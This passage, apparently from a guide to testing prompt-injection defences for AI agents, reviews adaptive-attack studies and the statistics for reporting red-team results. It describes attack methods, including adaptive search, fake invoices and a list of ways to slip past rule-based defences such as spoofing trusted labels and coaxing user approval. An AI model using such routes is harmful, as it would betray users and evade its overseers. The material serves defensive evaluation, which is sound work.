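An attacker with 15 attempts is more likely to succeed than one with a single attempt, even if it learns nothing between attempts, so the researchers ran a control on three scenarios. With the same limit of 15 attempts, an attacker that could see its history won 13 of 36 battles, and one that couldn't won none. Learning therefore accounted for the successes in those scenarios. Memory also helps the defender. In another control, attackers won 31 of 54 battles against defenders that didn't remember the exchange and 17 of 54 against defenders that did.

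The attackers found different weaknesses in different models. In a larger follow-up with 60 battles per model, Opus leaked a secret from its session 38 times but never fell for an invented authority. Gemini leaked the secret 12 times and fell for the invented authority 47 times. The researchers then added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the main task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, this reduced successful attacks from 110 of 270 battles to 70. It stopped every attack in the two scenarios that relied on false authority but made no difference to how often the secret leaked.

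These battles are only a partial model of an attack on an agent, because the defenders produced text and called no tools. Most combinations of scenario, attacker and defender had only five battles, so the overall rates are more reliable than those for individual scenarios.

### Twelve published defences

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations released *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, using attackers who could adapt to each defence and had a large budget. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

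The researchers used four kinds of attack: reinforcement learning, search by a language model (as in TAP), human red-teaming, and gradient-based attacks, which use a model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text. All four repeat the same cycle of proposing an attack, scoring the result, selecting the best attempts and updating the next proposal.

For most of the defences tested on AgentDojo, the researchers ran the search on 80 cases, with at most 800 queries per case. The table compares the search with AgentDojo's standard static attack on two models. Spotlighting marks outside text with special characters. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and blocks tool calls that appear in both runs, because the outside text must have caused them.

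| Defence | Benign utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack, Gemini | Search, Gemini | Static attack, GPT-5 Mini | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (Google's detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
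| ProtectAI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

Anyone who ran only the static attack on GPT-5 Mini would have concluded that it needed no defence. On Gemini, PIGuard resisted the search best but nearly halved the number of tasks the agent could complete. The median successful search took 13 queries against undefended Gemini and 46 with PIGuard. The extra queries would hardly hinder an attacker who can automate the search.

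The researchers warn that their success rates are "not necessarily comparable across defenses". For each defence, they kept the original paper's benchmark and definition of success, and chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The attacker beat StruQ by making a model produce a set phrase, but had to make an agent carry out a goal in AgentDojo to beat PIGuard. The success rates of 100% against StruQ and 71% against PIGuard therefore don't show that PIGuard is the better defence. Comparisons within the table are safer because its rows mostly share the same cases, attack and query limit, although the ProtectAI row leaves out goals that the detector made impossible by deleting the secret the attacker wanted. But the researchers ran only one search per case, and they note that results vary a good deal between runs.

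The MELON test also suggests that keeping the defence's design secret would have given little protection. When Llama 3.3 70B was the agent, an attack search given no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. When the search was given MELON's full design, it succeeded 95% of the time by writing attacks that behaved differently in the second run.

The researchers collected the human attacks through a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This result compares the combined attempts of many people with a single search. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

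The share of submissions that succeeded is even harder to interpret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 29% succeeded without a defence and 44% with spotlighting. Spotlighting is unlikely to have helped the attackers that much. Participants differed in skill and effort, nobody told them that a defence might be present, and some may have submitted many poor attempts to one challenge and few to the other.

An attacker that optimises a score may also exploit faults in the scoring. In the StruQ test, the trained attacker raised its score by repeating the target phrase many times, which worked because language models tend to echo repeated text. The researchers checked their successful attacks by hand to exclude such tricks.

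### AutoDojo's smaller budget

Ma and colleagues argue that *The Attacker Moves Second* establishes whether a defence can be broken in principle, but that its attacks relied partly on people, so other testers can't easily repeat them. They built AutoDojo to automate such attacks at low cost. Its attacker isn't told which defence is running or what the user asked for. It plants one text in a document that the agent reads while handling several different user requests, and is told only how many of those runs it hijacked. Ma and colleagues consider this feedback realistic because a thief who redirects payments can count the payments that arrive.

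AutoDojo first tries existing attacks and ranks them by success. A language model uses the ranking to suggest why some attacks failed and writes a new version, which AutoDojo tests in the same way. After six revisions, AutoDojo reports the most successful new version. Ma and colleagues ran this on ten defences and five models, using 389 cases from AgentDojo's Banking, Slack and Travel environments. They left out Workspace because the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in about half of its cases.

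The DataFilter defence is a language model that removes injected instructions from tool outputs. DRIFT plans the agent's tool calls from the user's request and has a model check later departures from the plan. ROPE blocks a tool call if a sensitive detail, such as an account number, came from untrusted text.

| Defence | Benign utility, GPT-4o-mini | Static attack, GPT-4o-mini | AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | AutoDojo, range for the other four models |
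|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 1.8–34.7% |
| Reminder to ignore instructions | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% | 1.0–29.6% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% | 1.8–36.2% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% | 1.0–30.1% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% | 1.5–26.5% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 0.8–10.5% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% | 1.3–7.2% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 0.5–4.6% |
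| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 1.0–9.0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 0.3–3.9% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3–1.8% |

The most striking result is the rise in attack success against PIGuard from 0% to 28%, but about three-quarters of the successes came from Banking. AutoDojo succeeded in 56.3% of Banking cases, 15.2% of Slack cases and 8.6% of Travel cases. In the example that Ma and colleagues publish, the user asks the agent to pay a bill whose contents the attacker has replaced with a plausible invoice. PIGuard finds no instruction to remove, and the agent pays. Bhagwatkar and colleagues criticised this task because the injection leaves no genuine bill. A real user would still lose money, but the attack plants false information rather than an instruction, as in the PIArena experiment where PIGuard made no difference.

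AutoDojo's success rate is sometimes lower than the static attack's because Ma and colleagues don't let it return one of the attacks it started with. A real attacker would use whichever worked better, so the higher of the two rates is the better estimate for each defence. Ma and colleagues give no margins of error and ask readers to rely only on large differences.

The last four defences in the table limit what the agent can do, and they held up best. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's success rate stayed below 8% against all four. The cost in lost work varied widely. CaMeL reduced benign utility by 40 points on this model, while Progent reduced it by less than four. (On AgentDyn's longer tasks, Progent also blocked most of the useful work.)

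### What to fix before the test and report afterwards

*The Attacker Moves Second* reports an attack success rate of 71% against PIGuard with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, while AutoDojo reports 0.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Both figures can be right because the agents, cases and attackers differed. A success rate under adaptive attack means little without a description of the attacker. The tester should write that description before starting, because otherwise it's tempting to stop the search for attacks when the number looks good.

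| Choice | What to state | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the defence | Nothing, its general type, or its full design and settings | Knowing MELON's design raised success from 76% to 95% |
| Knowledge of the task | The exact request, or only the kind of application | Tailoring attacks to each request raised AutoDojo's success in Travel from 8.6% to 15.7% |
| Feedback | Success or failure only, the agent's actions, or a detector's scores | Adding reasons for failure and PIGuard's scores lowered AutoDojo's success from 28.0% to 23.4% |
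| Attempts | The limit per case, the number of restarts, and whether success was still rising at the end | AutoDojo succeeded in 26.0% of cases with two revisions and 30.8% with twelve |
| Computing power | The attacker model, any training it had, and the total number of queries | Kurakin and colleagues found that every model they tested resisted less as the attacker became more capable |
| Human effort | The number of people, their skill, hours and prizes, and what they knew | One search succeeded in 69% of scenarios and a crowd in all of them |

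(The AutoDojo figures in the table are for PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini.)

More information doesn't always make an attacker stronger, so giving the attacker full access doesn't guarantee that a test was hard. Ma and colleagues think the attacker with access to PIGuard's scores concentrated on getting past the detector and wrote texts that no longer persuaded the agent. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a gradient-based attack on Qwen3-4B that could use all the model's internal values succeeded 24.1% of the time, while TAP, the search described earlier, saw only the agent's responses and succeeded 45.2% of the time.

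In the same study, attacks written to work across many tasks did at least as well as attacks written for one known task. This differs from the AutoDojo result for Travel, so a tester with the resources should try both kinds of attack.

### Defences that limit actions

*The Attacker Moves Second* did not test CaMeL or similar defences, because a plan made in advance would certainly have stopped the attack in most of its scenarios. The researchers suggest testing such defences on tasks where the agent's next step depends on what it reads.

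*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field is repeating an old mistake. It says developers have validated every defence that enforces limits outside the model only on static benchmarks, the method that had made detectors look strong. "Every" is an overstatement, because the paper acknowledges that Progent's developers tried adaptive attacks on their own system and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. But a developer's test of its own product doesn't replace independent testing, and the paper is right that no standard test of this kind existed.

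They then tested Progent themselves. Progent checks each tool call with ordinary code, but a language model writes the permissions and can widen them as the agent reads new text. The adaptive attack targeted this model by presenting the attacker's goal as a harmless, already approved step. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and the test used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments. The figures are averages over three runs.

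| Attack success | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped against the standard attack, but the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. The undefended agent already resisted every attack in Workspace, so Workspace adds nothing to the comparison. Excluding Workspace, the averages are 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%.

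The adaptive result is much weaker evidence. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence should succeed at least as often as one designed without it, but this one succeeded less often. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the friendly disguise made the agent less likely to obey. They did not run the adaptive attack on the undefended agent, so we can't tell whether Progent stopped it or it would have failed anyway. The attack was also a single handwritten template that nobody revised after it failed. They acknowledge that the low figure may reflect a weak attack. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on this kind of defence, which is another reason to want an independent test.

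AutoDojo is a better test in some respects because it revises its attacks and covers four of these defences on five models. It probably still understates the risk that remains with Progent or DRIFT in place. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed the attacks with a cheaper model supervising the agent, then measured them with GPT-4o in that role. AutoDojo's attacker also doesn't know which defence it faces, so it can't plan its attacks around a particular set of rules.

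An attacker who does know the rules has several options that don't involve fooling a detector:

- Reach the goal using only actions that the rules already allow.
- Make untrusted text appear to come from a trusted source, if the defence relies on labels that an attacker can influence.
- Persuade the user to approve the action, if the defence asks for approval in doubtful cases.
- Leak information indirectly, for instance through errors that occur only when a secret has a certain value. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind in their own system.

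Narisetty and colleagues propose a test that includes all of these except the first, which they name as their next study. They would also count how often the defence asks the user for approval, because people who see many requests may stop reading them. The low rates for CaMeL and ROPE are good evidence that rewording an attack won't beat them. This is expected from their design, since they check where a value came from and don't try to recognise malicious text. Until somebody runs such a test, there is much less evidence about how they would do against an attacker who looks for gaps in the rules.

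### When the attack fails

As Progent's result illustrates, a low success rate under adaptive attack can come from a strong defence or a poor attacker, and the rate alone doesn't distinguish them. *RAISED* describes a defence trained to resist injections, which the researchers tested against the PISmith attacker. For most combinations of model and defence, the attacker never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. The researchers left these runs out of their results rather than publish them as near-perfect resistance, explaining that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

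Kurakin and colleagues recently showed how much the choice of attacker matters. By late 2026, attacks carried over from Gray Swan's public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The only adaptive attacker with public code and weights that they could find did very poorly even against older models. They then built a stronger one, in which teams of AI agents search for attacks in parallel and share notes on what worked. It could reliably make models, including ones that had looked robust in the contest, carry out unrelated actions. They tested the Gemini models without the separate protections Google adds, so the result applies to the models and not to Google's products.

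*AutoPI* (2026) points out that a test can overstate a defence's strength if it leaves out an attack technique, however well the attacker adapts within the techniques it does try. Using several different attackers partly fixes this. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, the best single attacker model found 15 distinct successful inputs against Claude Opus 4.6, and three attacker models together found 25. The three models also had three times as many battles, so some of that gain came from extra attempts.

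A tester can check the attacker before drawing conclusions about the defence. The simplest check is to run it, with the same budget, on the undefended agent and on a defence that others have already broken. If it fails there too, its failure against the new defence is not evidence that the defence works. The tester should also plot success against the number of attempts. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, the curve was still rising at the fifteenth round, so the published rates are too low for an attacker who continues for more rounds. A flat curve is more reassuring, but it may only mean that this attacker has stopped producing new kinds of attack.

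*The Attacker Moves Second* notes that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". How reassuring that result is depends on how hard the testers tried to break the defence.

### The case for static tests

Held-out static attacks are still useful. *RAISED* defends relying on them by arguing that resisting attacks chosen without reference to the model is a separate question from resisting an attacker who specialises in it. That's a fair position as long as the results are used to claim only the first kind of resistance. Static tests also have practical advantages.

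Testing one static attack on the 949 cases in the current AgentDojo takes 949 agent runs, while a search that allows 250 attempts per case could take about 237,000. A small team can run the static test after every change to its defence, and perhaps the search before a major release.

Static tests are also repeatable. If a new version of an agent fails more often on the same attacks, the cause is probably a change in the agent, apart from chance variation. With an adaptive attacker, the cause may instead be a difference in how the attacker's search for attacks went. Other testers often can't repeat that search, because researchers tend to keep adaptive attackers private for fear of misuse.

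A static test can also measure how well a defence handles ordinary distribution shift, when attacks come from new authors or appear in new applications. If the tester holds out the attacks written by one model, the result estimates how often the defence stops attacks by a comparable author who isn't targeting it. The success rate from an adaptive test doesn't predict what share of incoming attacks will succeed. A rate of 28% means that one particular attacker found a working text for 28% of the cases within its budget.

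The main weakness of a static attack set is that it goes out of date. AgentDojo's standard attack now succeeds so rarely against many models that testers can't use it to rank their defences. Replacing it with attacks from a recent adaptive test works only if the tester chooses them carefully. *Adaptive Adversaries* replayed the attack sequences from 62 successful battles three times each against every defending model. The sequences worked in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally succeeded against and in 11.8% of trials against the others. A set collected from one model would therefore make that model look far worse than the others.

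Transfer also depends on which model an attack beat first. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26 of 36 trials against Gemini, while those that had beaten Gemini succeeded in only 6 of 114 against GPT-5.4. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the same pattern in Gray Swan's contest, where attacks on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones but not the reverse. It makes sense to collect new static attacks by attacking several of the most resistant agents available.

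Running both tests also helps a tester interpret each result. An adaptive attacker who can reuse the static attacks should do at least as well as those attacks, so a lower adaptive success rate means something is wrong with the search, as probably happened in the Progent test. If the static rate is low and the adaptive rate is high, as with Meta-SecAlign's 2% and 96% on AgentDojo, the defence stops familiar attacks but not an attacker who targets it. If both rates are low and the same adaptive attacker beats other defences, the developer has good evidence that the defence resists attacks up to the stated budget.

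The static test should come first, because there is little point in searching for adaptive attacks if the defence already fails against fixed ones. If the defence passes, the tester can follow CAISI's procedure, which is to develop adaptive attacks on some user tasks and measure how well they work on others. The tester can then add the successful attacks to the static set for the next version, as long as the developers don't train on them.

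## Calculating uncertainty, reusing the test set and reporting the result

A defence that stops all 300 attacks in a test may still let through one attack in a hundred. If the true success rate is p and the attacks are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 attacks this gives 1%. A defence with a higher true rate would stop all 300 less than one time in twenty.

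*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same formula to tests for harmful outputs. A model that produces no harmful outputs on 520 prompts, the size of one well-known benchmark, could still have a true failure rate of up to 0.57%. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance of passing all 520. To claim that fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeds, a developer needs to run 2,995 independent attacks with no successes, or about 4,700 with one success.

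The usual margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is useless when there are no successes, because it comes to zero. A Wilson interval avoids this problem. With no successes in 144 cases, its upper limit is 2.6%.

### Related attacks

Suppose the 300 attacks are really 30 rewordings of each of 10 techniques. If one wording fails, the other 29 will probably fail too, so 300 failures are weaker evidence than they seem. The standard correction uses the number of wordings per technique, m, and the correlation ρ between the outcomes of two wordings of the same technique:

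effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With m = 30 and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the effective sample is 300/15.5, or about 19, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 15%. A set of 300 attacks that covered more techniques would give a much lower upper bound.

| 300 attacks, none successful | Effective sample (ρ = 0.5) | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 techniques, 1 wording each | 300 | 1% |
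| 100 techniques, 3 wordings each | 150 | 2% |
| 30 techniques, 10 wordings each | 55 | 5% |
| 10 techniques, 30 wordings each | 19 | 15% |

Writing more wordings of each technique barely increases the effective sample size. A formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of people's ratings of chatbots, implies that a group of related observations is never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation within the group. If ρ = 0.5, the limit is two per technique, so 3,000 wordings of each of the 10 techniques would raise the effective sample size only from 19 to 20.

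The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and a tester can't estimate it from a clean result, because every attack had the same outcome. With a correlation of 0.1 the bound for 10 techniques would be about 4%, and with a correlation of 1 it would be 26%. A tester can estimate the correlation from the undefended agent, where some attacks succeed, but it may be different once the defence is running.

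Kaur also warns that putting an effective sample size into a formula meant for independent trials gives only a rough approximation. A beta-binomial model, which gives each technique its own success rate, is better. For 10 techniques, 30 wordings of each and a correlation of 0.5, its upper bound is about 7%. The bound is lower because a technique that works even occasionally has 30 chances to succeed. The 15% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic, although 1% is still far too optimistic.

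*SoK* (2026) grouped attack templates from several benchmarks into clusters by similarity. Within a benchmark, two templates that used the same techniques fell into the same cluster 98% of the time, compared with 39% for templates that used different ones. Across benchmarks, templates with the same techniques almost never shared a cluster. This suggests that another project's version of a technique adds more variety than another rewording from the same project, although the clustering doesn't measure whether attacks succeed together.

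When some attacks do succeed, the tester can calculate a clustered standard error, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for related test questions. In slightly simplified form it is

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over techniques of (sum of (sᵢ − s̄) within the technique)² )

where sᵢ is 1 if attack i succeeded and 0 if it failed, and s̄ is the average. If outcomes within a technique go the same way, their deviations add up before the squaring and the error grows. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. An error that is 50% too small has to be doubled.

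### Repeated attempts

If an attacker can try k times and each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes 63% over 100 attempts. But an average of 1% can arise in several ways, and the chance of success over repeated attempts depends on which one applies.

| What lies behind the 1% average | Cases lost within 100 attempts |
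|---|---|
| Every case has a 1% chance per attempt | 63% |
| One case in ten has a 10% chance, the others none | 10% |
| One case in a hundred always succeeds, the others never | 1% |

Real attempts aren't independent because much stays the same between them. A detector that has blocked an email will usually block an identical copy. The agent's response may still vary because most models choose their words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave a small Llama model the same prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls this randomness. A single run agreed with the majority of the 20 only 92.5% of the time. The agents tested by He and colleagues ran at temperature zero, which makes results easier to reproduce but nearly removes the chance that a failed attack will work when repeated. If the deployed agent runs at a higher temperature,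 the test should too.

Attempts can also succeed more often than independence predicts, because attackers learn from earlier attempts. Dingeto and Leeney measured the effects of retrying and adapting separately on 96 scenarios. Allowing retries raised attack success by 13.6 percentage points over a single attempt, and letting the attacker adapt its text added another 8.3 points. They conclude that both contribute, but the 95% interval for the gain from adapting runs from −4 to +21 points, so that gain could easily be due to chance.

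It is therefore better to measure success within 1, 10 and 100 attempts than to calculate the figures for 10 and 100 from the figure for one. Kaur adds that a campaign of a hundred attempts, each building on the last, counts as one trial. To get a second trial, the tester has to start again with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

One failed campaign can still be strong evidence that an agent isn't weak, if the attacker breaks weak agents much more often than strong ones. In an example from Kaur, a campaign breaks 90% of weak agents and 10% of strong ones. If it fails, the odds that the agent is weak fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead breaks 85% of strong agents, a failure lowers the odds by only a third. A high attack success rate alone therefore doesn't make an attacker useful for telling weak agents from strong ones.

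### Comparing two defences on the same cases

When the PIPETTE study compared training sets, attacks hijacked the agent trained on PISmith's collection in 19 of 40 cases and the agent trained on RL-Hammer's in 11. If each agent had faced its own random sample of 40 cases, the 20-percentage-point gap would have a margin of error of about 21 points, so the result would be inconclusive.

Both agents faced the same 40 cases, however, and a paired comparison can use that. McNemar's test sets aside the cases in which both agents had the same result and looks at how the others divide. Its p-value is the chance of a division at least this uneven if the two agents were equally easy to hijack. The totals of 19 and 11 fit many different divisions:

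| Both agents hijacked | Only the PISmith-trained agent | Only the RL-Hammer-trained agent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 7 | 12 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 19 | 11 | 0.20 |

The result could therefore be quite convincing or fairly weak. A reader needs the outcome of every case for both agents to tell which, or at least the four counts (both agents, only the first, only the second, neither), but He and colleagues give only the totals.

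Even the counts would leave some doubt, because each total comes from whichever of three attacks did best against that agent, and the two totals may come from different attacks. It would be cleaner to compare the agents under one attack at a time, or to count a case as lost if any of the three succeeds. The cases are also related, since all ten from the Slack environment share one attacker goal and seven of the ten from Travel share another. McNemar's test assumes independent cases, so its p-values are probably too small. Miller's clustered standard error for paired differences can account for this.

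The gap of eight cases was also the largest of four that the study reported, and the largest of several gaps is more likely to be due to chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, corrects for this with Holm's method. With four comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/4, or 0.0125. The gap of eight would meet that threshold only if every case that hijacked the RL-Hammer-trained agent also hijacked the other one.

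### How scores give away a secret test

Developers can overfit to a test without seeing the attacks in it, because every score gives them some information about its contents. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this in *The Ladder* with machine learning competitions, where participants submit answers to test items and see only a score. A cheater submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each item. Each of these sets matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. After k submissions on a test of n items, the majority vote's score exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n), but the vote does no better than chance on other items.

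Honest developers can do something similar by accident. Suppose 20 versions of a defence all have a true attack success rate of 10%, and their results on 300 attacks vary independently. The lowest measured rate will typically be about 7%, so a developer who keeps that version and reports its result understates its true rate by about three percentage points.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. A simulated analyst kept features that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined the best 500 into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out set was above 63%, because the analyst had already used that set to choose the features.

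Both papers propose an algorithm that controls which test results the developer sees. Dwork and colleagues compare each result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two are close, the developer gets only the training result, and so learns almost nothing about the held-out set. If they differ, the developer gets the held-out result with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops returning results. Blum and Hardt publish a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeat the old one. The worst possible error of their method grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

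The guarantees assume independent test items, so 300 rewordings of ten techniques would get much less protection than 300 unrelated attacks. In practice, though, reuse doesn't always do serious harm. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a real contest on the competition platform Kaggle and found little overfitting. For an injection test, a few simple limits are probably enough:

- **Few submissions.** One scored run per release is a reasonable limit. The maintainer should count by organisation, because *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed under Blum and Hardt's method grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.
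- **Rounded scores.** Rounding has to be coarse to help. Blum and Hardt's attack still works if scores are accurate to within 1/√n, which is about six percentage points for 300 attacks. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which gave no protection. Results for each technique reveal more than one total, so the maintainer should release them rarely.
- **A final untouched set.** The Kaggle contest used 3,600 items for the public scores and kept 8,400 for the final ranking. An injection tester can do the same, with whole techniques assigned to one part or the other, and run the final part once.
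- **Scheduled replacement.** The maintainer can retire the set on a fixed date and publish it. Running a few unchanged agents on both the old and new sets shows how much of any change in scores comes from the new attacks.

### Open, gated and private tests

Keeping a test set secret keeps its attacks out of training data but makes its mistakes harder to find. Researchers discovered AgentDojo's impossible bill-paying task because they could read the benchmark's data and scoring code. The security company HiddenLayer argues that public attack collections are essential for transparency but go out of date as developers train on them, which inflates detection rates. HiddenLayer sells testing and protection, so it benefits from doubts about public tests, but evidence from held-out datasets also suggests that detection rates on public collections are inflated.

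| | Open | Gated | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | AgentDojo | AgentRedBench | The outside firm's 72 scenarios for Claude Code |
| Outside checking | Anyone can inspect and rerun every case | Outsiders can inspect the code and request a score | Outsiders can read only what the tester publishes |
| Contamination | Likely, and hard to rule out | Possible through repeated scores or leaks | Lowest if the tester uses the set once |
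| Trust in the maintainer | Little needed | Needed for the scenarios, the scoring and equal access | Needed for nearly everything |

For AgentRedBench, a gated test, Dingeto and Leeney released the code, their detector and the descriptions of the 24 applications, but withheld the scenarios. The maintainer, StackOne, gives developers an overall attack success rate but no record of individual runs. Each version of the scenario set is fixed, so two scores on the same version are comparable. But StackOne also built a detector that it evaluates on those scenarios, so a competitor has to trust StackOne to treat both companies' products alike.

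Withholding individual results also prevents anyone but the maintainer from making a paired comparison. The simplest remedy is to publish the four counts for each pair of defences, which reveal nothing about the attack text. The maintainer can also publish a checksum of the scenarios at the start and the scenarios themselves when it retires them, so outsiders can confirm that nothing changed and look for faults.

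Neither gating access to the attacks nor keeping them private protects them completely. Testing an agent that runs on another company's servers sends that company every attack, so the tester needs an agreement that the company won't store the attacks or train on them. A small team will often do best with an open benchmark for daily work and a private test set for the final result it reports.

### A one-page report

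Public reports often leave out basic counts. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. It also matters whether a report counts prompts or answers. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reports a harmful response on 4 of 328 prompts, but the model answered each prompt five times. The card doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640, so readers can't work out how often a user would have received one.

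A report should also name the attacks that the test left out. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across several sessions, for instance by corrupting an agent's long-term memory. Reports on most tests should list these attacks as a known gap.

The template below fits on a page. The example is invented, and its intervals are at the 95% level.

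| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The strongest sentence that the results support | Fixed attacks in unfamiliar wording succeed at most about 2% of the time against our email agent |
| Threat | Who plants the attack, where, and what they know | A stranger who can send email and knows that a detector is running |
| System | Versions, prompts, temperature and thresholds, with the date they were frozen | Agent 4.2, detector 2.1, default temperature, frozen on 1 November |
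| Splits | What was new to the defence, and earlier uses of the test set | New wording and new writing model, familiar techniques; first use |
| Static attacks | Successes, attacks, techniques and runs per attack | 0 of 300; 100 techniques with 3 wordings each; one run per attack |
| Interval | The bound with and without related attacks | Up to 1% if independent; up to about 2% with an assumed correlation of 0.5 |
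| Attacker budget | Attempts, feedback, separate campaigns, and the result with no defence | 20 campaigns of up to 250 attempts, told only success or failure; 5 succeeded (25%, interval 11% to 47%); 18 succeeded with no defence |
| Decoys | Kinds, sources and number flagged, with the expected share of attacks in real traffic | 12 of 400 flagged (3%, interval 1.7% to 5.2%); four kinds from two outside sources; about 1 email in 100,000 is an attack |
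| Lost work | User tasks lost and gained when the defence is added | 72 of 97 completed without it, 68 with it; 7 lost and 3 gained |
| Known gaps | Attacks, languages and channels not tested | No attacks through tool descriptions or across sessions; English only |

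## Comparing test results with real deployments

A team can follow every rule for reporting a test and still not know how well its defence will work on real email. Researchers in network intrusion detection, who look for break-ins in network traffic, faced the same problem. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared detection systems for DARPA, the US military's research agency. To protect privacy, it invented both the attacks and the ordinary traffic around them, much as agent testers now invent inboxes.

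### Detectors that learned the simulation

The laboratory claimed that its simulated ordinary traffic resembled that of Air Force bases. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh found no evidence in the public record that detectors would raise about as many false alarms on it as on real traffic. Real networks carry plenty of strange but harmless traffic from badly written software, and the published descriptions gave no sign that the simulation included any. On four days that McHugh checked, the simulated base carried between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, compared with about 10,000 at an engineering school with about 1,000 machines.

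Probes, in which an intruder looks for a way in, were by far the most common attacks in practice but made up only 64 of about 310 in the data, so an overall detection rate was unlikely to match performance in the field. The other attacks hit only a handful of machines. A developer could have cut false alarms just by making the detector ignore every other machine, although McHugh doesn't accuse anyone of doing so.

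McHugh's answer to whether any of this mattered was "perhaps and perhaps not". Experimenters often use artificial settings, but they then have to show that the setting didn't affect the result.

Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory evaluation data*, compared the evaluation's simulated traffic with real traffic from a university department's server and found artefacts, which are accidental regularities caused by the way the simulation worked. If a technical detail never varies in the simulated normal traffic but differs in attacks because another program generated them, a detector can catch attacks it has never seen, with hardly any false alarms, by checking that detail alone. On a real network the detail varies all the time, so it is useless for detecting attacks.

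Mahoney and Chan then mixed real traffic into the simulation and reran five anomaly detectors. The detectors caught fewer attacks, but for more plausible reasons. The lower scores were therefore probably a better guide to performance on a real network.

The same thing can happen in an agent testbed. If a language model writes every harmless email, the inbox will contain few of the garbled forwards, newsletters and automatic notices that fill a real one. A detector may then do well only because the harmless emails are tidier than real ones.

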